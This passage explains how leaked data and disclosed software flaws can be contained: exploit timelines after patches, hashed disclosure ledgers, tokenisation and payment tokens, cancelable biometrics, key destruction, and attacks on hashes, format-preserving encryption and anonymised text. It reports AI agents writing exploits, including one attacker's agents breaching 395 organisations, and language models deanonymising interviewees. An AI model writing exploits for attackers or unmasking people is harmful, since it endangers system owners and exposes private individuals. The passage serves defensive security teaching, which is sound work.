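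AI probably didn't cause the decline that Verizon found. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Abbasi blames the number of affected copies, which grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years in the Qualys records. Owners repaired more of them than ever but couldn't keep up.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known leak of this kind involved EternalBlue, an *exploit*, or program that takes advantage of a flaw. The US National Security Agency had developed it to break into Windows computers through their file-sharing service. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the agency warned it that the exploit might leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

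On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer and encrypted the files on each. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap between patch and attack at 59 days. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the patch at any time in that period. The next month, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue.

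In March 2017, Microsoft patched the vulnerability used by the EternalBlue exploit, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The patch protected only the computers whose owners had installed it. If Microsoft had been able to revoke EternalBlue like a key, the published exploit would have been useless against every computer.

### How quickly attackers use a disclosed flaw

Google's researchers found that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and they estimate −7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative time means attackers used the flaw before a patch existed. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average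 is −7 days, even though owners had 5 days to patch nine of the ten.

Attackers also leave most flaws alone. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google observed attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed from January to August 2026. Even so, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute most of the increase to flaws that were already public and suggest that AI tools may be helping attackers turn patches and announcements into exploits.

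Attackers can find the vulnerability by comparing the program before and after a patch. If the new version checks the length of a file name and the old one didn't, an overlong file name is the obvious thing to try. This used to take an expert days or weeks. AI can't explain most of the fall since 2018, because until recently models were poor at this work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model almost never wrote a working exploit without help, and that the company's newer model, Mythos Preview, was far better.

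Xiao and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how fast the newer model works. They gave it 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. For each patch, it first had to write a script that crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one, then an exploit that read a secret file normally out of its reach. It produced the crash for 14 patches and the exploit for 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Firefox's developers publish fixes in their public code before they release them to users, and for these patches the median gap was 19 days.

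The model had no source code for Windows, so it worked from the compiled programs. It still produced exploits for 8 of 21 flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

These tests leave out much of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer. An attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection.

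At least one attacker seems to have automated those steps too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an attack on print-management software that began on 31 August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, so restricting access to the best models wouldn't have stopped them.

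In the illustration, an attack 59 days after the patch reaches 26,000 installations, while an attack after one day reaches 98,000. Owners would have to patch much faster than in any of these measurements to limit the earlier attack to 26,000.

### After a premature leak: PHP2Shell

The PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a website's server. Researchers found them in August 2026 with the help of AI and agreed to an *embargo*, under which everyone who knew would keep quiet until the patch was ready. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) uses the PHP Foundation's timeline to recount how the embargo failed in several ways.

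| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers spread on forums and social media, without technical details |
| 19:30 | The PHP project warns users and brings the patch forward from 22 to 21 October |
| About 20:00 | Calif, which reported the flaws, accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company, releases software containing the fix |
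| 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patch |

After such a leak, the developer first has to judge how much has become public. At 15:00 very little seemed to be public, but a developer should treat even a vague leak as serious. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. The medical-supplies company can judge this more easily, because its engineer's note explains the flaw in full. If the flaw is in someone else's program, the company should also tell that program's developer privately at once.

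A *workaround*, such as switching off the faulty feature, can protect users until they get the patch. Attackers can also learn from it which feature to study, so it helps most when users can apply it quickly. Users should get workarounds from the developer, because other advice may be wrong. Root.cz's *Vážné chyby v PHP umožňují vzdálené spuštění kódu, unikly před oznámením* reports that advice to switch off one PHP setting was spreading online. Ondřej Surý, who prepares PHP for the Debian operating system, called the advice nonsense and said an AI had probably invented it.

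If there is no good workaround, an owner can take the server offline, just as a company might accept an outage to stop the use of a leaked key. CERT-EU advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider isolating their servers. French public administrations and the University of Vienna took websites down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

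The PHP project then had to decide how much earlier to release the patch. It could have released it that evening, but operating systems such as Debian distribute their own PHP packages and needed time to prepare them. An immediate release would have let attackers study the fix before many users could install it. The project delayed the release by less than a day and warned users to be ready, without describing the flaws.

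Chainguard released its version more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now work out the flaws from it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying he had first consulted several other researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP* reports these events and how the first leak may have started. The consultant who posted the identifiers said a contact had told them there was no embargo, and that the contact had heard the same from someone else.

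Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Few seem to have succeeded at first. A security researcher told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026) that most of the public exploits didn't work reliably on real servers, partly because servers randomise where programs sit in memory. He expected the exploits to improve.

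AWS later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the first known leak. It couldn't say how the attacker knew about them. The attacker may have learned of them from an earlier leak or found them independently, so a developer can't assume that an embargoed flaw is secret just because nobody has mentioned it in public.

### Proving knowledge of a flaw without disclosing it

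Someone who finds a flaw may want to prove it before a patch exists, for example to get credit for the discovery. The finder can do this with a *cryptographic hash*, a digest like those that Hugging Face used to check its packages:

1. The finder writes a report *r* and adds a long random number *s*.
2. The finder calculates the hash *h* = H(*r*, *s*) and publishes only *h*.
3. After the patch, the finder publishes *r* and *s*.
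4. Anyone can calculate H(*r*, *s*) and check that it equals *h*.

With a good hash function, nobody can practically calculate the report from its hash. Finding two different reports with the same hash is also impractical, so the finder can't swap in another report later. The random number prevents attackers from guessing the report. Without it, if a report only named one of 10,000 programs and one of 20 kinds of flaw, an attacker could hash all 200,000 combinations in about a second and see which one matched.

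Anthropic began using this method in April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% of its findings were still unpatched, so they published hashes of 15 reports and exploits and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic has since set up a public list of hashes. According to Anthropic (2026), the list had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and the company had by then reported 5,087 flaws to developers and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight.

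The hashes don't prove that the flaws are real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind the hashes "could be empty", so readers have to wait for the reports to find out. The dates on Anthropic's list come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An outsider who wants to check a date needs an independent copy of the list from that time.

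A finder could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), withdrawn entries stay on the list with a label, so readers can count them. This helps only if readers also watch for entries that Anthropic never reveals.

Publishing a hash of a report does not force the finder to reveal the report on time. About three weeks after the list appeared, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identified ten entries that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. The list also omitted the only Mythos Preview discovery for which Anthropic had given an official identifier in April, though Anthropic's page included it by November. In several cases a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, which suggests that someone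 else had found the flaw first. A hash can show that Anthropic knew about a flaw by a certain date, but not that it was the first to know.

Publishing the full report can also help attackers if many owners haven't patched yet. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details of flaws it reports from January 2027 onward. Half of the installations in the illustration would still be exposed by then. The wait may hold back less capable attackers, but an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could have worked out many of the flaws from the patches on the first day.

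## Replacing sensitive data with revocable tokens

The medical-supplies company couldn't revoke the diagnosis in its leaked log because anyone who opened the ticket could read it. The log could instead have contained a *data token*, a stand-in such as "DX-8K2V7" that means nothing by itself. A stranger would then have needed a service run by the company to turn the token back into the diagnosis, and the company could have blocked the request.

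Replacing sensitive values in this way is called *tokenisation*. Most of the company's systems then hold a token instead of a copy of the diagnosis, and the company can cancel and replace the token.

### How tokenisation works

The company keeps the originals in a *token vault*, a protected store that links each data token to its original and decides who may look it up. To store a diagnosis:

1. the order form sends the diagnosis to the vault, along with a credential that identifies the form;
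2. the vault checks the credential;
3. the vault generates a random token and stores it next to the diagnosis;
4. the vault returns the token, and the order database, the support tool and the backups store only that.

*Detokenisation* means turning a data token back into the original value. When a pharmacist needs to see the diagnosis, her program sends the vault the token and its own credential. The vault checks whether that program may see diagnoses, records the request, and returns either the diagnosis or a refusal.

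The *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011), published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for businesses that handle card data, describe the same sequence for card numbers. The guidelines add that some vaults can slow down or reject abnormal requests, which can greatly reduce the damage from a stolen credential. Suppose the support tool normally looks up 40 diagnoses an hour and the vault allows it at most 100. Someone who steals the tool's credential and uses it for two hours can read at most 200 diagnoses, or 0.4% of the records if the company has 50,000 customers. Without the limit, the thief could probably copy every record.

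Most programs never need the original sensitive data. For example, a shop that has a token for a card often has no reason to see the card number again. The council suggests that a shop that doesn't need the number should have no way to retrieve it.

The drawback is that the vault holds all the originals in one place. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that the vault is often the most attractive target for attackers and that a break-in there could compromise the whole system. An outage at the vault also stops every program that needs an original. In 2015 the council issued more detailed advice for makers of tokenisation products. It covers encrypting the card numbers inside the vault and logging requests to detokenise, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). The advice is only guidance, and the council has no programme for checking products against it, so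 buyers have to check products themselves.

### Random tokens and reversible encryption

A random token has no mathematical connection with the original, so recovering the original requires the vault's records. Some systems instead calculate the token with *format-preserving encryption*, which uses a secret key to turn a 16-digit card number into a different 16-digit number, so old software that expects 16 digits keeps working. A random token can have 16 digits too, but the vault has to store every token it issues and keep the list identical in all its data centres, whereas a server using encryption needs only the key.

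After a leak, random and encrypted tokens differ in much the same way as API keys that a server looks up and signed access tokens that it checks offline. The vault can cancel a random token by deleting one row. An encrypted token has no row to delete, and anyone with the key can decrypt it on their own computer. The company can get nearly the same control over encrypted tokens by using a key service that keeps a list of tokens to refuse, but only until the key leaks.

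When tokens are made by encrypting card numbers, a leaked key could expose all current and future tokens made with it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. As with an encrypted backup, switching to a new key doesn't protect old copies. The council treats these tokens as encrypted card numbers, so its rules on protecting card data may still apply to them. Random tokens can't be decrypted with a leaked key, but a thief who copies the vault's records in readable form does just as much damage.

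A third method uses a hash of the card number as the token, but an attacker can guess the number and check each guess against the hash. Many systems display a card's first six and last four digits, which leaves six unknown digits, or a million combinations. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, so it rules out nine combinations in ten. An attacker can hash the remaining 100,000 in under a second. The council therefore recommends mixing a strong secret value into the hash and preventing anyone from matching the hashed numbers with the shortened ones.

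### One token per value or one per recipient

Suppose the company shares some records with a courier, an insurer and a laboratory. It could identify a customer by the same token in all three sets of records or by a different token for each recipient.

If the courier, the insurer and the laboratory all have the same token and the courier leaks it, cancelling it also disrupts the other two. With separate tokens, the company needs to cancel only the courier's. It also knows who leaked the token, because nobody else had that one. Someone who gets records from both the courier and the insurer can't match them by token, but may still be able to match them by name or address.

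Separate tokens make some legitimate work harder. The insurer and the laboratory can no longer find their shared customers by comparing lists, and have to go through the vault instead. The company may well prefer that, because it can then decide whether to allow the comparison.

The council also distinguishes *single-use* tokens, which stand for one transaction, from *multi-use* tokens, which always stand for the same card number. A shop needs multi-use tokens to recognise a returning customer. But repeated tokens can reveal information. If the vault issued the same token for every diagnosis of epilepsy, anyone who knew one patient's diagnosis could identify the other patients who have it, so the vault should issue a new token for each record.

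### When the company can cancel a leaked token

Cancelling a leaked data token protects the original only if:

1. the token tells its holder nothing by itself;
2. every way of turning it back into the original passes through a service that can refuse;
3. the holder has not already obtained the original.

A token can fail the first condition if the surrounding text reveals what it replaced. If a support ticket replaces a customer's diagnosis with a token but quotes her asking about needles for her insulin pen, a reader can infer diabetes without access to the vault.

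The second condition usually fails because someone makes a convenient copy. An analyst might export the vault's table to a spreadsheet, or a program might keep recent results in memory to avoid querying the vault each time. Even after the vault deletes the token, the spreadsheet still links it to the diagnosis.

The third condition depends on what happened before the cancellation. If the vault handles and logs every lookup, the company can check the log to see whether anyone turned that token back into the diagnosis between 9:00 and 11:00.

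A stranger who has only the token usually can't do much with it, even before the company cancels it, because he also needs a credential that the vault accepts. Cancelling the token protects the customer if the stranger later steals such a credential. If he already has one, the company should revoke the credential first, since he could also use it to look up other tokens.

### How payment tokens work

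Card payments are the largest use of tokenisation. EMVCo, owned by the major card networks, writes the technical standards for card payments. Its *payment tokens* look like card numbers and travel through the same networks, but an issuer can restrict a token to a particular device, merchant or use, which makes it less valuable to a thief (EMVCo, 2024).

EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation* (2023) describes how an online shop gets a token for a customer's card:

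1. The customer types her card number into the shop's website.
2. The shop sends the number to a token service provider, often the card network itself, along with an identifier for the shop.
3. The provider may ask the customer's bank to check that she is the cardholder.
4. The provider records the link between card and token in its vault and sends the shop a token that only this shop can use.
5. The shop stores the token and doesn't keep the card number.

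When she buys something, the shop sends the token through the card network. The network checks that the payment comes from the right shop and in the expected way, and the bank approves or declines it against the real card. Some payments also carry a *cryptogram*, a code valid for only one transaction. EMVCo makes it optional for cards that a shop has stored. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* says a payment token needs a cryptogram, other sufficient restrictions, or both. Without either, a stolen token would be as useful to a thief as a card number.

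### A card stored at 20 merchants

Suppose a customer has stored her card at 20 merchants and one of them suffers a leak.

| | All 20 store the real number | Each stores its own merchant-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do | Try the number at other shops | Very little at other shops, because the network refuses the token there |
| What someone has to cancel | The card number | One token |
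| What the other 19 merchants need | The new card number | Nothing |
| What the customer notices | A new card, and perhaps some failed payments | Probably nothing |

The card networks run services that send new card numbers to merchants automatically, so the customer may not have to update all 19 herself. But her next payment to a merchant that doesn't take part will fail.

The difference grows quickly with the number of merchants. If *n* merchants store a card and each has a probability *p* of a leak in a year, the card leaks *np* times a year on average. Each leak of a real card number requires changing it at all *n* merchants, or *n*²*p* changes a year, while each leak of a merchant-bound token requires changing only that token, or *np* changes a year. For 20 merchants and an assumed 2% chance of a leak at each, that is 8 changes a year compared with 0.4.

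Tokens also help when the real card number leaks from somewhere else. In EMVCo's example, a customer reports suspected fraud, and the bank blocks her old number and issues a new one. The token service provider then links her existing tokens to the new number. Merchants keep using the same tokens and receive only the last four digits of the new card, so they can show her which card she is choosing.

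If a customer loses her phone, the bank can suspend the token on it as soon as she reports the loss, and delete the token later if she doesn't find the phone. Her plastic card has a different number and keeps working. The token provider updates its vault before it sends any instruction to the phone, so a thief probably can't prevent the suspension by switching the phone off.

A payment company can obtain one token for a card and share it among several merchants, which EMVCo describes as efficient. If one merchant leaks the token, cancelling it affects all of them. A merchant that wants the benefit in the table should therefore ask whether other merchants share its tokens.

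### What payment tokens don't protect

The shop still handles the real card number briefly when the customer first types it in. Criminals who add malicious code to the payment page can copy the number before the shop asks for a token. Someone who takes over the shop's systems might also be able to order goods with the stored tokens, because the payments would come from the right merchant.

Payment tokens also do little to hide a customer's purchases. A leaked order history shows what she bought whether it lists a card number or a token. EMVCo has also created an identifier, the *payment account reference*, that links a card to all its tokens. A passenger might start a train journey by tapping her phone and end it by tapping her card because the phone's battery has died. The railway receives two different numbers, but the shared reference lets it charge her for one journey.

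The reference can outlast the card. In EMVCo's example of a replaced card number, the new number keeps the old reference, although this depends on the policy of whoever controls that range of numbers. If two merchants leaked order histories that included the reference, a stranger could tell which orders came from the same account, even after the bank had replaced the card.

Visa (2026) plans to attach more data to its tokens, including where someone is using a token and who is paying. It will also rate how trustworthy each use seems, based on the token's history. This may help banks refuse stolen tokens, but each payment will carry more information about the customer.

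Visa's own figures suggest that payment tokens have become common. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, says there are more than 17.5 billion Visa tokens, over three times the number of physical Visa cards (Digital Transactions, 2026). In October 2025, he gave a figure of more than 16 billion, up from 10 billion in May 2024, and a goal of tokenising all online purchases (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says Company Now a Payments 'Hyperscaler'*). Visa also says that the share of transactions using tokens in central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 26% in 2023 to 70% in 2026.

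These figures don't show how many merchants have deleted the real card numbers. A shop that stores both the number and a token gets almost no protection from the token if its database leaks. In 2024 Visa also claimed that tokens had prevented $650 million in fraud over the previous year, but that figure depends on an estimate of how much fraud would have happened without them.

### E-mail aliases and virtual card numbers

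Customers can use the same idea without waiting for a merchant to adopt it. An e-mail forwarding service can give someone a different address, or *alias*, for each website and forward the messages to her real inbox. If a shop leaks its alias and spam arrives, she can switch off that alias without affecting her other addresses. She should give the shop a new alias first, or she may miss order confirmations and password resets.

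The alias has to be unrelated to the real address. Some e-mail providers let people add a label to their usual address, as in maria+shop@example.com, but a spammer can remove the label. Even a good alias hides only the address. The shop still has the customer's name and delivery details, and all mail sent to the alias passes through the forwarding service.

A *virtual card number* is a separate number that a bank gives a customer for one shop or one purchase, often with a spending limit. She can close it after a leak without replacing her main card. It works at shops that don't use payment tokens, but it doesn't hide her name, her address or what she bought. Closing the number doesn't end a contract, so a gym that can no longer charge the card may still demand its fee.

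### India's Aadhaar Virtual ID

India has used revocable stand-ins for its national identity number, the 12-digit Aadhaar number, which more than a billion people have and which is meant to last for life. In 2018 the agency that runs Aadhaar introduced the Virtual ID, a random 16-digit number that a person can give to a bank or phone company instead. Only the holder can create a Virtual ID, and creating a new one cancels the old one. The bank sends the Virtual ID to the agency, which finds the matching Aadhaar number and confirms the person's identity.

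A Virtual ID isn't much use as a permanent customer number because the holder can replace it at any time, so the agency also gives many organisations their own token for each person. A phone company always gets the same token for a given customer, but her insurer gets a different one, so the two companies can't use these tokens to match their records.

The main weakness of the Virtual ID is that it came years after the Aadhaar number it was supposed to protect. By then, many organisations had stored people's Aadhaar numbers, and some of those numbers had leaked. Using a Virtual ID was also optional. It can't protect the name, address and photograph that an organisation may receive along with the confirmation, and the agency still knows which organisation asked about whom.

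### Replaceable biometric templates

In 2001 three IBM researchers, Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle, proposed what they called *cancelable biometrics*. The system distorts each fingerprint in a fixed way and stores only the distorted version, called a *template*. At every login it distorts the new reading in the same way and compares the result with the template. If the template leaks, the system switches to a different distortion and enrols the user again. Two organisations can also use different distortions, so nobody can easily match their files.

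The distortion should be hard to reverse even for someone who knows how it works. As a simplified example, suppose a fingerprint is a set of points with positions from 0 to 100, and the system folds the print at 50. A point at 80 then lands on 20, while a point at 20 stays there, so a thief who sees a point at 20 can't tell where it started. With 30 such points there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible originals, though a thief who knows what real fingerprints look like could rule out many of them.

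To cancel this template, the system folds the print at a different place, say 60. The point at 80 now lands on 40, where a point originally at 40 would also be. If the thief steals the new template too, he knows that the original position was either 20 or 80 and also either 40 or 80, so it must be 80. A system can replace a card number any number of times, but with a weak distortion each replacement reveals more of the fingerprint. Researchers have reconstructed usable fingerprints from some of the published schemes.

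The distortion also makes it harder to recognise people. Two readings of the same finger are never identical, so the system has to accept close matches, and folding makes templates from different fingers more alike.

A replaceable template does not help if the thief has the original fingerprint, for instance from a drinking glass or the files stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management. He can make a copy of the finger and hold it against the reader. The system will apply the new distortion to the copy just as it would to the real finger, and may let him in.

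### Destroying the key

Encryption is another way to cancel data that has spread to many places. Suppose the medical-supplies company encrypts each customer's diagnosis with its own key and stores the keys separately. The company's database, 30 nightly backups and a contractor's copy then hold only the encrypted version. When a customer asks the company to delete her data, it destroys her key, and every copy becomes unreadable, including any the company has forgotten.

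Deleting a row from a token vault has much the same effect as deleting an encryption key, except that the random token left behind doesn't contain the diagnosis. An encrypted copy still does, so it stays safe only as long as nobody can break the encryption.

Whether destroying the key helps after a leak depends on what the stranger took.

| What the stranger has | Can he read the diagnosis after the company destroys the key? |
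|---|---|
| The encrypted record | No, unless he breaks the encryption |
| The encrypted record and the key | Yes |
| A decrypted copy, for example from a report or a support ticket | Yes |
| The encrypted record, and later a backup that contains the key | Yes |

A thief who has only the encrypted record can't read it, even while the key exists. Destroying the key removes the risk that he will steal it later. A company that still needs the diagnosis can remove the same risk by re-encrypting its own copy under a new key and then destroying the old key.

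Destroying a key means destroying every copy of it. Companies usually back up their keys, since losing one by accident would make the data unreadable for them too. If the medical-supplies company keeps backups of its key store for 30 days, a thief who breaks into those backups 29 days after the company deletes the customer's key can still recover it and read her diagnosis.

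## When tokenised data can still be exploited

Cancelling a data token helps only if the thief needs the vault to recover the original data. He may already have a copy of the vault's records or a credential the vault accepts. He may also be able to work out the original data without querying the vault, using the token itself, how often it appears, or the text around it.

### A stolen vault or a stolen credential

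A company can encrypt the vault's records and keep the key in a *hardware security module*, a device that works like the key service described earlier. A thief who steals only a backup of the vault then can't read it. The module doesn't help if the thief steals the credential of a program that is allowed to query the vault, because the vault will return the original data to anyone using that credential.

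In the earlier example, a limit of 100 lookups an hour held such a thief to 200 diagnoses in two hours. But if nobody notices him, he can copy all 50,000 in about three weeks. An alarm for unusually heavy use may not catch him if he keeps to the support tool's normal 40 lookups an hour, and at that rate he finishes in 52 days.

Restricting lookups to specific purposes works better against a patient thief. Suppose the vault lets the support tool see a customer's diagnosis only while that customer has an open ticket. If 60 customers have open tickets, the thief can read 60 diagnoses, plus those of customers who open tickets later. The vault has to check the ticket system itself, because a thief could lie about the purpose of a lookup. The stolen credential also mustn't allow the thief to open tickets, or he could open one for every customer.

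The vault can also return less than the original value. A delivery program may need to check whether a parcel has to stay cold, and the vault can return yes or no without revealing that the parcel contains insulin.

The EU's pseudonymisation guidelines recommend limiting and logging both the replacement of values and its reversal, according to Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, a law firm's summary. Limiting how often a program can create tokens matters because, if the vault always issues the same token for the same phone number, a thief can submit one number after another until the vault returns the token he is trying to reverse.

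### Tokens calculated from the original

If a company uses a plain hash as the token, the thief can make these guesses on his own computer. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in

10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

New York City made this mistake with taxi records it released in response to a public-records request. The records covered more than 170 million trips in 2013, with hashes in place of the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' medallion numbers. Both kinds of number follow short, known patterns, so a programmer was able to hash every possible number and recover the originals.

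Some ways of calculating a token are much harder to reverse. The times below are for trying every ten-digit phone number on one computer.

| How the company calculates the token | Time to reverse one token | Time to reverse a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hash that includes a different random number for each record, stored beside it | 10 seconds | 116 days |
| The same, with a deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second | 32 years | 32 million years |
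| Hash that includes a long secret key | Impractical unless the key leaks | Impractical unless the key leaks |

A plain hash is weak because the thief can reverse the whole file in one pass through the possible numbers. Adding a random value to each record forces him to start again for every token, but it hardly protects a particular customer he wants to find. A slow hash protects that customer better, although 1,000 computers would cut the 32 years to under 12 days.

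A secret key is stronger, but anyone who steals it can recover every phone number in the file. A random token avoids this because there is no calculation to repeat. Mondaq's *EDPB release pseudonymization guidelines to enhance GDPR compliance* lists random generation among the safeguards in the EU guidelines.

A thief can hash the hundreds of millions of e-mail addresses that have leaked in earlier breaches and look for matches, even though there are too many possible addresses to try them all.

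### Identical tokens and linked records

Even a random token can reveal the value it replaced if the company reuses it each time that value appears. Suppose the medical-supplies company gives a market researcher 10,000 order records, with the same random token for every occurrence of a diagnosis, and the file leaks. A thief can count how often each token appears and compare the counts with published industry sales figures to infer which diagnosis it represents.

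| Token | Orders in the file | Diagnosis with a similar share of industry sales |
|---|---|---|
| DX-M4 | 5,200 | Diabetes, about 50% |
| DX-T9 | 2,900 | Sleep apnoea, about 30% |
| DX-B2 | 1,000 | Incontinence or a stoma, about 10% each |
| DX-K7 | 900 | Incontinence or a stoma, about 10% each |

He can match the first two tokens with some confidence. The last two have counts too close to tell apart, but if he knows the diagnosis of one customer with either token, he can work out both.

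Issuing a new token for every record prevents this, but then the researcher can no longer count orders by diagnosis, so the company would have to count them and send only the totals.

A token that always stands for the same customer causes a different problem, because it links all her orders. Say each of the company's 50,000 customers orders three times a year, on three random days. A neighbour who saw the delivery van on all three days could look for those dates in the leaked file. There are 8,038,030 possible sets of three days, so the expected number of other customers with the same set is

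50,000 / 8,038,030 ≈ 0.006.

The neighbour has almost certainly found her token and can read everything else in the file about her. If the company had given only the month of each order, about 174 other customers would share her pattern, assuming her orders fell in three different months. Real orders aren't random, but Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found a similar result in mobile-phone records in 2013, when four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people.

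The company can also change each customer's token every month, so that nobody outside the company can link more than a month of that customer's orders. This makes the file less useful for studying how customers behave over a year.

Someone can use linked records against a person without learning her name. In an example from the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), several websites tell an advertising company which pages a visitor opens, and identify her only by a code calculated from her device's characteristics. The company recognises the code on every site and chooses adverts for her accordingly. The EDPB, in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on how to apply the law, considers her identified because the company can tell her apart from others and treat her differently.

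### Attacks on format-preserving encryption

Format-preserving encryption turns a number into another number of the same length. NIST approved two methods for doing this, FF1 and FF3, in March 2016. It reports that several groups of researchers have since found vulnerabilities in them when the set of possible inputs is small enough.

Both methods split the number into two halves, use the secret key and one half to change the other, then swap the halves and repeat. Each change is called a *round*, and FF3 uses eight. If the number has only four digits, each half has 100 possible values, and an attacker who sees enough encrypted numbers may be able to detect patterns.

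FF1 and FF3 also take a *tweak*, an extra input that needn't be secret, such as a record number. Using a different tweak for each record makes the same value encrypt differently, which prevents the kind of counting that revealed the diagnoses.

In 2017 Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay showed that FF3 used the tweak unsafely. FF3 combines the tweak with the number of each round so that no two rounds are the same. An attacker can choose two related tweaks so that the first four rounds under each match the last four under the other. Comparing the results lets the attacker target four rounds at a time, which is much easier than attacking all eight. If the set of values is small, the attacker can then work out how FF3 encrypts every value under those tweaks, without learning the key. The attack requires getting many numbers encrypted under tweaks the attacker chooses, which not every system would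 allow.

NIST responded with a draft, *Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, that shortened the tweak from 64 bits to 56 to block the attack. The draft also required larger sets of values, which the 2016 standard had only recommended. In 2021 the cryptographer Tim Beyne published an attack on the repaired version too. In February 2025, *Methods for Format-Preserving Encryption* announced NIST's second draft, which drops FF3 and raises the minimum set size for FF1. NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version yet.

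FF1 is the only method left. In its *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025), the telecoms company Ericsson asked NIST to hold a competition for new ones, because old databases still need encrypted values that fit their fields.

The first of NIST's two drafts set the minimum at one million possible values. The six middle digits of a card number, which many systems hide, just meet this minimum. A diagnosis from a list of 300 is far below it, so the company should use random tokens for diagnoses.

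### When the surrounding text identifies someone

Suppose tokens replace the customer's name and diagnosis in a support ticket, but she has also written: "I coach the junior rowing team here, and my pump failed on Saturday at the lake regatta." Anyone who finds the regatta's website may be able to name her, and "pump" suggests diabetes. Cancelling both tokens wouldn't prevent either inference.

This kind of detective work used to take a person hours. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models could do it. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li gave 24 of the interviews to a model that could search the web, and identified 6 of the scientists by matching their projects to published papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*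 (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried 33 of the interviews and identified 9 scientists, with 2 wrong answers. The researchers in both experiments had no list of the real names, so they judged the matches themselves.

Lermen and colleagues also ran a test on people whose identities they knew. They found 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarised what each had written, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of them (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

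In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles, comparing language models with an older method that had been used on film ratings. When 99% of each method's matches had to be correct, the models identified 45.1% of the users and the older method identified 0.1%. The older method was designed for tables of ratings, so its poor result on ordinary writing isn't surprising. The users in the test had also linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they weren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

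Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether editing a text protects the people it describes. They used a model to write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models also named 15% to 28% without web search, apparently from what they had learned in training, so keeping someone's details out of search results wouldn't fully protect them.

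The researchers then tried several kinds of editing on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had succeeded. The table gives the average success rate of 12 configurations.

| What the researchers did to the text | People correctly named |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75.1% |
| Masked names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masked them and reworded the rest | 45.9% |
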